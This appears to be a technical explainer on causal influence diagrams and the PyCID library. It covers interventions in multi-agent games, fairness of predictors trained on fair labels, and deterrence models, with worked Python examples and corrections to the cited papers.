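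Randomised decision rules cause a further difficulty, because the answer to a counterfactual question can depend on how the random numbers are generated. Suppose the system hires 80 per cent of non-graduates and rejected one of them. Would it have hired that worker if its rule had been to hire 90 per cent? If the system draws a number from 1 to 100 for each worker and hires when the number is within its quota, this worker's number was between 81 and 100, so the probability of being hired under the higher quota is one half. If the system makes a fresh draw for each rule, the probability is 90 per cent. Both designs hire the same share of workers, so hiring data can't be used to distinguish them. Hammond and colleagues adopt the second design as a convention, with an independent draw for every rule and every observation. A modeller who knows how the system generates its random numbers should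 use that knowledge instead.

With a pre-policy intervention, the agents may also play a different equilibrium in the imagined world, so the modeller has to decide how much to infer about it from the observed equilibrium. The paper's main approach is to solve the changed game from scratch. An alternative in its appendix recomputes only the decision rules that the intervention could affect and keeps the rest.

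### The hiring game in PyCID

The code below adapts the listing in the 2023 paper to version 0.8.2.

```python
import pycid

game = pycid.MACID(
    [("T", "D1"), ("T", "U1"), ("T", "U2"), ("D1", "D2"),
     ("D1", "U1"), ("D2", "U1"), ("D2", "U2")],
    agent_decisions={1: ["D1"], 2: ["D2"]},
    agent_utilities={1: ["U1"], 2: ["U2"]},
)
worker = lambda T, D1, D2: 5*D2 - T*D1 - 2*(1 - T)*D1
firm = lambda T, D2: 3*T*D2 - 2*(1 - T)*D2 - T*(1 - D2)
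game.add_cpds(
    T=pycid.bernoulli(0.5),  # 1 means hard-working
    D1=[0, 1],               # 1 means university
    D2=[0, 1],               # 1 means a job offer
    U1=worker,
    U2=firm,
)

for rules in game.get_ne("enumpure"):
    game.add_cpds(*rules)
    print(game.expected_utility({}, agent=1),
          game.expected_utility({}, intervention={"D1": 1}, agent=1))
```

According to Fox and colleagues, the "enumpure" solver makes `get_ne` return the equilibria in which no agent randomises. This game has three, and the loop installs each one and computes the worker's expected payoff, first without an intervention and then with forced attendance. The printed pairs should be 5 and −1.5, 5 and 3.5, and 3.5 and 3.5, in some order. This is the post-policy version because the agents' decision rules are already in place when the intervention happens.

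For the announced lottery, the user fixes the worker's rule first and then solves for the system's. Only one decision-maker is left, so a `CID` is enough:

```python
lottery = pycid.CID(
    [("T", "U1"), ("T", "U2"), ("D1", "D2"),
     ("D1", "U1"), ("D2", "U1"), ("D2", "U2")],
    decisions=["D2"],
    utilities=["U2"],
)
lottery.add_cpds(
    T=pycid.bernoulli(0.5),
    D1=pycid.bernoulli(0.5),
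    D2=[0, 1],
    U1=worker,
    U2=firm,
)
lottery.add_cpds(lottery.solve()["D2"])
print(lottery.expected_value(["U1"], {}))
```

The worker's decision is now a chance node without an arrow from temperament. The worker's payoff is a chance node too, since the solver would otherwise maximise the sum of both payoffs. The result should be 4.25. If two or more agents can still respond, the user would keep the `MACID` class, turn only the fixed decision into a chance node, and call `get_ne` again.

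The user has to collect the answers from the different equilibria and fill in the ranges. The loop returns −1.5 and 3.5 but does not show that *q* could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It also misses the equilibrium in which some attend. Finding that equilibrium requires a solver that allows randomisation, but the user can instead enter its two decision rules as probability tables.

Hammond and colleagues describe PyCID as covering only predictions and interventions, so counterfactuals also take some work by hand. For the worker who stayed away, two runs are enough. The first installs an equilibrium and computes the probability of each temperament given `D1 = 0`. The second uses these probabilities as the new table for `T`, keeps the system's rule, and sets `D1` to 1. This works because the observation gives information only about temperament. For questions that depend on the system's random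 draws, the user must add those draws to the diagram as chance nodes.

### Interventions that only some agents know about

So far, either every agent could adapt to an intervention or none could. In reality, a worker may have another job offer that the firm hasn't heard of, while the firm has a new hiring quota that it hasn't disclosed. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the theory to such cases. They build every intervention from four operations:

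1. Replace the table or rule of an ordinary node, possibly with different parents.
2. Set a mechanism variable, or change how an agent chooses it.
3. Add an ordinary node.
4. Remove an ordinary node.

Their first theorem is that these operations are sound and complete, meaning that each is a valid causal intervention and that any causal intervention can be built from them. To prove completeness, one simply adds every node of the desired game, removes every node of the old one, and then sets how the agents choose. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a short sequence of operations for making a particular change.

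According to the second theorem, whichever agents know about each intervention, the operations can be arranged in stages so that each agent's view of the game matches some stage. If two agents know about different interventions, one can apply those the first agent knows about, undo them, and then apply those the second knows about. An algorithm then goes through the stages in order, solving the game at each one and fixing the rules of the agents whose view matches it.

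One of the paper's examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a prisoner who stays silent while the other confesses gets five years instead of three. Somebody tells Alice that both will go free if both stay silent, then withdraws the offer before Bob chooses. In the game Alice thinks she is playing, both staying silent and both confessing are equilibria. If she picks between the two at random and Bob confesses as usual, the expected total sentence is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 years. Without the offer it would be 4 years, so the apparent reward makes the prisoners worse off on average.

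The result depends on Alice choosing at random. Even with the offer, silence is never better for her than confessing and is worse if Bob confesses, so trembling-hand perfection would rule out silence and the offer would change nothing. The algorithm also draws one equilibrium at random at each stage, so a single run gives only one of the possible answers.

Mishra and colleagues treat commitment in the same way, as an announced intervention on an agent's own rule. In their example, the leader gets 2 in the only equilibrium. It gets 3 if it publicly commits to an action that would otherwise be a mistake, because the follower changes its reply. Publicly committing to randomise between the two actions can raise this to about 3.67, if the follower breaks a tie in the leader's favour. If the leader commits in secret, the follower doesn't change its reply. The paper says the leader then gets 2,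 but its payoff table gives 1, which is less than the leader gets without committing.

They also show that the system's best rule in the hiring game stops depending on the worker's rule if university attendance is compulsory or if the worker's education is hidden from the system. Hiding it is the better choice. Without that input, the system hires everyone, so the worker has no reason to go to university and gets 5, as much as in the best of the original equilibria. The firm still gets 0.5 without the information.

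The paper presents its algorithm as pseudocode and does not link to an implementation. A footnote refers readers to PyCID for finding equilibria, but Fox and colleagues last changed PyCID's repository in September 2023, so it is unlikely to contain the 2024 algorithm. For a small game, a user can work through the stages by hand with the two PyCID programs above by solving the game as one agent knows it, fixing that agent's rule, editing the diagram and solving again. Mishra and colleagues say the calculation is intractable in general and leave tests on larger games to future work.

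## How AI safety and fairness studies have used the software

Papers on causal influence diagrams often cite PyCID, but a citation doesn't show that they ran it. Mishra and colleagues, for example, refer readers to PyCID but work out the effects of commitment by hand in an appendix. They also list studies on fairness, deception, safer objectives and finding agents in data as applications of causal diagrams, without saying whether any of them used software. Fox and colleagues give a similar list of seven safety and fairness papers, four of which date from 2019 or 2020, before PyCID was first released. Small diagrams can often be analyzed by hand. Testing gender in the seven-node grade predictor, for instance, meant following two paths.

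One fairness study did need a program, because it asked how often something happens across a large number of models.

### Unfair predictions from fair labels

In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) studied when the disparity between two groups is larger in a machine-learning model's predictions than in its training data. Two of them, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, had also worked on PyCID. In these cases the labels, the outcomes the model learns to predict, may be perfectly fair, although people often blame unfair models on unfair data.

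To measure the effect, one first takes the difference between the two groups' average labels, then the difference between their average predictions. The *introduced total variation* compares the sizes of these two gaps:

ITV = |gap in predictions| − |gap in labels|

If it is positive, the model has widened the gap.

In the paper's first example, job applicants take a test, and a model predicts from their degree whether they will pass. Among the men, 80 per cent have a degree in maths and 20 per cent in statistics. Among the women, the shares are the other way round. Mathematicians pass 51 per cent of the time and statisticians 49 per cent, so the groups' results hardly differ. What the model does with this depends on how its developers score it:

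| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who pass the test | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.012 |
| Average prediction, if the model outputs a probability and is scored by squared error | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.012 |
| Average prediction, if the model must say "pass" or "fail" and is scored by correct answers | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In the last row, the best rule is to predict that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. A difference of two percentage points between the degrees becomes a difference of 100 points in the predictions. The introduced total variation is 0.6 − 0.012 = 0.588.

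The paper links to a PyCID notebook that analyses its examples. The following code is a separate, minimal version of this one for PyCID 0.8.2:

```python
import pycid

cid = pycid.CID(
    [("A", "D"), ("D", "Y"), ("D", "P"), ("Y", "U"), ("P", "U")],
    decisions=["P"],
    utilities=["U"],
)
cid.add_cpds(
    A=pycid.bernoulli(0.5),  # 1 means a woman
    D=lambda A: pycid.bernoulli(0.2 if A else 0.8),    # 1 means maths
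    Y=lambda D: pycid.bernoulli(0.51 if D else 0.49),  # 1 means a pass
    P=[0, 1],
    U=lambda Y, P: int(Y == P),
)
cid.add_cpds(cid.solve()["P"])

def gap(node):
    women = cid.expected_value([node], {"A": 1})[0]
    men = cid.expected_value([node], {"A": 0})[0]
    return abs(women - men)

print(gap("P") - gap("Y"))
```

The result should be 0.588. For the squared-error version, a user would replace the last two entries with `P=[0, 0.49, 0.51, 1]`, a short list of possible scores, and `U=lambda Y, P: -(Y - P)**2`. The result should then be zero, apart from rounding.

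An older fairness standard called *separation* requires the prediction to be independent of gender once the true outcome is known. Ashurst and colleagues prove that for pass-or-fail outcomes, a model that satisfies separation can't widen the gap. However, a model that doesn't widen the gap can still violate separation. The squared-error model leaves the gap at 0.012, but among applicants who pass, it gives men slightly higher predictions than women.

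### What the graph can rule out

Ashurst and colleagues also give a graphical criterion for whether the best predictor may have to widen the gap. A graph meets it if some requisite input, meaning one that could help the predictor, is d-connected to the sensitive attribute. Degree is such an input. If a graph has no such input, at least one optimal predictor gives both groups the same average prediction, whatever the numbers are. The criterion is also complete, meaning that for every graph that meets it, there is some choice of numbers under which every optimal predictor widens the gap.

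Most realistic graphs will meet this criterion. A second result is more useful to a developer who can choose how to score the model. Under squared error and some other scoring rules, the optimal prediction is the expected value of the label given the inputs. The best predictor can then be forced to widen the gap only if the sensitive attribute is also missing from the inputs and knowing it would improve the predictions. These two conditions amount to the test for value of information, so a user can check them with `pycid.admits_voi(cid, "P", "A")`. In the hiring example this should return `False`, because gender has no bearing on the test result once the degree is known.

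It should return `True` for the example of a music course, in which students take a first test and a model uses the result to predict whether they will pass the final one. Half of the students of each gender have high aptitude. The final test is fair, and 95 per cent of students with high aptitude pass it, compared with 5 per cent of the others. The first test is biased against women with high aptitude, 90 per cent of whom pass it, compared with all men with high aptitude. Among students with low aptitude, 5 per cent pass the first test.

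The diagram has arrows from gender and aptitude to the first test, and from aptitude to the final one. The first test is a collider. The model sees its result, and this opens the path from gender through the first test and aptitude to the final test. A woman who fails is more likely than a man who fails to have been misjudged, and a model that doesn't know the student's gender can't allow for this. These are the best predictions under squared error:

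| First test | Gender unknown | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.903 |
| Failed | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.136 |

Without gender, the average prediction is 0.52 for men and 0.48 for women, although both groups pass the final test equally often. With gender as an input, both averages are 0.5 and the gap disappears. (At least one text version of the paper has 0.01 for men who failed, but the averages would then differ.)

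This contradicts the common advice to keep sensitive attributes away from a model. In general, under these scoring rules, a predictor that receives the attribute never has to widen the gap. Ashurst and colleagues warn, however, that this guarantee is about averages. Women who passed the first test now get a slightly lower prediction, 0.903 instead of 0.905, and may object even though women who failed gain more.

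The guarantee also fails if the school accepts everyone whose prediction is above 0.5. It then accepts exactly the students who passed the first test, 52.5 per cent of men and 47.5 per cent of women, whether or not the model is given their gender. Accepting each student with a probability equal to their prediction would preserve the equal averages, but few schools would want to explain a lottery to applicants.

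### A narrower gap that hides a new penalty

A model can narrow the overall gap and still introduce a new form of unfairness. In another of the paper's examples, a model learns to imitate human reviewers' résumé scores from the applicant's degree alone. The reviewers rate maths and statistics equally, at 5, but unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80 per cent of mathematicians and 20 per cent of statisticians.

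The model doesn't take gender as an input, so it gives each degree its average score, which is 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics. This penalises statistics for being popular with women, which no reviewer did. The model still counts as an improvement by introduced total variation, which is −1.28 because the gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72.

Ashurst and colleagues detect this by comparing *path-specific effects*. They calculate how much the score would change if gender affected it only through the degree. This effect is zero in the reviewers' scores, because the reviewers value both degrees equally, but 0.72 in the model's scores. An auditor who had decided in advance that the path through the degree was fair, because a degree is a reasonable basis for judging applicants, would miss the problem.

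If all paths from the attribute to the prediction count, the graphical criterion for this effect is the same as the one for a response incentive, so `admits_ri` can check it. Measuring the size of the effect generally takes more causal knowledge than measuring the gap, which requires only data on gender, labels and predictions.

### A thousand random models

Completeness guarantees that some numbers widen the gap, but not that such numbers are common. Ashurst and colleagues construct suitable numbers by hand in their proof. In one case, a model that must answer yes or no, as in the hiring example, receives a test result that is almost a coin toss, and the introduced total variation reaches 0.98.

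They used PyCID to find out how common the effect is:

1. Generate random diagrams with six nodes that meet the criterion.
2. Fill in the tables with random probabilities.
3. Find the best predictor and compute the introduced total variation.
4. Count how many of 1,000 such models have a value above 0.01.

The share was 20 per cent for the first criterion, with predictors scored by correct answers, and 16 per cent for the second, with scoring rules that reward the expected value. Changing the number of nodes or the density of arrows did not seem to affect the results much.

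With 1,000 models, chance alone could shift these figures by about two and a half percentage points either way. Drawing the probabilities at random adds a larger uncertainty, because nobody knows whether they resemble the relations between gender, schooling and exam results in any real population. The figures therefore don't mean that a particular model has a one-in-five chance of widening a gap. The two percentages also come from different sets of diagrams, so they can't be used to compare the scoring rules. The experiment does show, as the proof could not, that the effect occurs without carefully chosen numbers.

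The program is essential here. Each step is simple for a diagram of six nodes, but nobody would do it 2,000 times by hand.

A user called sbenthall later reported that the paper's notebook stopped with an error because a `CID` object no longer had the function `is_dconnected`, according to Ecosyste.ms. The report is now closed. The same user asked for a value-of-information test for games and contributed an option for laying out drawings, so at least one person other than its developers has used the library in some depth.

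### A cyberattack with uncertain figures

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (Vonk, Kononova and colleagues, 2026) uses influence diagrams with several agents to study deterrence between states. It models a state that fears a cyberattack on its power grid, ports or hospitals. The state can share intelligence with allies, improve cyber resilience across society, use offensive cyber operations, restrict foreign suppliers' access to its market, publicly threaten retaliation, or do nothing.

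In the small diagram, the defender chooses a measure, and the attacker then attacks or holds back. The damage falls into one of three classes, from negligible to massive disruption. Each side's action also lowers its own utility. Because the defender observes nothing before choosing, the first version of the model can be solved by comparing six average utilities.

Nobody knows the costs, damages and probabilities, so Vonk and colleagues took initial ranges from the literature, and seven mostly junior analysts adjusted them once after seeing them plotted. A program then drew 1,000 sets of values from these ranges and ranked the six options for each set. The code is public.

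In the first version, the attack is a chance node whose probability depends on the defender's measure. Restricting market access was often the best option, despite its cost, because it both discourages attacks and limits their damage. Doing nothing was very rarely best. Threats and offensive operations were among the best options for some sets of figures and among the worst for others. They work only by changing the attacker's mind, so they give the defender no protection if that fails.

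Vonk and colleagues also measured which inputs affected the results most. For market restrictions, the results depended most on the probability of deterring an attack and the cost of the restrictions, and less on how well the restrictions limit the damage. An analyst with time to improve only one estimate should therefore choose the probability of deterrence, which is probably also the hardest to estimate.

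The study then modelled the attack as the attacker's decision and computed subgame perfect equilibria for the same 1,000 sets of figures. Attacks became rare. To see why, take an invented example in which an attack costs the attacker 20 and does damage of 50, which the attacker counts as a gain of 50. The attacker is 30 better off if it attacks, so it does. If the defender spends 10 on a measure that reduces the damage to 15, an attack would leave the attacker 5 worse off, so it does not attack and the defender loses only the 10 it spent. In the chance version, the same measure might only reduce the probability of an attack from 60 to 40 per cent.

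Attacks are therefore rare partly because of the assumptions that the defender knows exactly what the attacker stands to gain and can choose the cheapest measure that will deter an attack. Real states rarely know this about each other, as Vonk and colleagues explain in describing why such threats are hard to deter.

HCSS, the Hague research institute whose data lab hosts the code, describes the model as a practical tool for policymakers. The study is better evidence for the method than for market restrictions. The program drew each input independently, even though expensive measures may well be more effective. Vonk and colleagues call the experiments "semi-synthetic" and expect the general patterns to be more reliable than the ranking of individual measures.

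### One intervention in eight equilibria

In *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025), Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova offer a guide for practitioners who want to combine causal models with game theory. They say that practical applications "remain limited" and cite research suggesting that people avoid such models because the models are hard to understand and implement. They mention PyCID only as an existing tool, and recommend building a tool that also helps collect the necessary numbers from experts.

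Their main example is another deterrence game. A state is strong or weak with equal probability and issues either an explicit warning or a vague one. An adversary sees both the warning and the state's strength, then decides whether to attack. It gains 1 by attacking a weak state and loses 1,000 by attacking a strong one. The state gets 1 if the adversary doesn't attack. If the adversary attacks, a strong state gets 0 and a weak one gets −1.

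The game has eight equilibria without randomisation. In the one the paper uses, strong states give explicit warnings, weak states give vague warnings, and the adversary attacks only weak states. The paper then supposes that allies force the state to give an explicit warning after both sides have fixed their policies. A state that chose to give an explicit warning gets 1 because it must be strong, while a state forced to give one gets 0 on average because it is strong only half the time.

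These answers are correct for that equilibrium. Working through the other seven gives a wider range:

| State gives an explicit warning | Number of equilibria | Payoff after an observed explicit warning | Payoff after a forced one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when strong | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Always | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only when weak | 2 | −1 | 0 or −0.5 |
| Never | 2 | cannot occur | 0 or −0.5 |

The lower figure appears in two equilibria in which the adversary plans to attack a strong state if the state gives an explicit warning. The state never gives this warning by choice, so the adversary loses nothing by planning to attack. When allies force the warning, the adversary attacks and loses 1,000. Subgame perfection rules out this plan and leaves four equilibria, in all of which a forced warning gives 0.

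The loop used for the hiring game would produce these answers if given a different diagram and payoffs. A program can easily compute an intervention's effect in every equilibrium, whereas someone working by hand tends to stop after one.

A user called MaartenCVonk, who is probably Vonk, reported that PyCID failed to find an equilibrium in a game with perfect recall. Neither the title of that report nor the 2025 paper links this use of PyCID to a published result.

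### Computed or only cited

Hammond and colleagues used PyCID and Gambit to produce the results of their timing experiment, in which nine agents each placed a coin, so the table includes that experiment.

| Study | Subject | What software did | Size of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashurst and colleagues | Fairness of predictions | PyCID produced the simulation results; the theorems don't depend on it | 6 nodes, 1,000 models per criterion |
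| Hammond and colleagues, 2023 | Solving games | PyCID and Gambit produced the timings | Up to 9 agents |
| Vonk and colleagues, 2026 | Deterring cyberattacks | Published code produced the results | 2 decisions, 1,000 sets of figures |
| Vonk and colleagues, 2025 | Guide to causal games | The paper cites PyCID as a tool | 2 decisions |
| Mishra and colleagues | Interventions in games | The paper cites PyCID as a way to find equilibria | 2 decisions |

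These studies use small models, and none analyses a deployed AI system. In the three that report computed results, the program was useful for solving many models or comparing ways of solving them.

### Looking for counterexamples

A model can widen the gap between men and women even if it isn't given anyone's gender. Ashurst and colleagues show this with the music course, a hand-built example, and use random models only to estimate how common the effect is. In their second sample, no predictor was given the sensitive attribute, and 16 per cent widened the gap by more than 0.01. A researcher who drew 20 such models would have had a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one that did so, which means a random search could also have shown that the effect exists.

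A single random model with an incentive that a criterion excludes would refute the claim that the criterion is sound. Random sampling can't refute completeness, because that requires showing that, on some graph, the criterion allows an incentive that no choice of numbers produces. Four-fifths of the models in the first sample didn't widen the gap by more than 0.01, even though the criterion is complete.

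Testing random probabilities also misses cases that depend on an exact tie. In the redesigned grade predictor, a rule that favours women over men is optimal only if high and low grades are equally common. Random draws will almost never produce that tie, so even a long search could suggest that no optimal rule discriminates. A researcher who suspects such a case has to set the probabilities equal deliberately.

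Software can also help check examples worked out by hand. In one part of their proof, Ashurst and colleagues use a label that copies the sensitive attribute half the time and is otherwise a fair coin toss. The label is 1 for 75 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other, a gap of 0.5. The paper gives the gap as 0.75, which makes the introduced total variation 0.25 instead of the correct 0.5. The proof still holds because it only requires the introduced total variation to be positive.

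Mishra and colleagues make two errors when they move the hiring game to a town where everybody is hard-working. First, for comparison, they say that a worker in the original equilibrium where some workers attend university gets a job with probability 9/10. That is the probability for hard-working people, but lazy people get a job with probability 4/5, so the average is 0.85. Second, they list payoffs in the new town of 5 for workers who attend university and 4 for those who don't. These figures should be swapped, because everyone there gets a job and attending university lowers a worker's payoff by 1.

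Replacing the temperament table in the hiring program with `T=pycid.bernoulli(1)` would reveal the second slip. The loop should then print six equilibria, four with a payoff of 5 in which workers stay away and two with a payoff of 4 in which they attend. The paper has only three. The program lists each of them twice because it counts strategies as different even when they differ only in what a lazy worker would do, although the change leaves no lazy workers.
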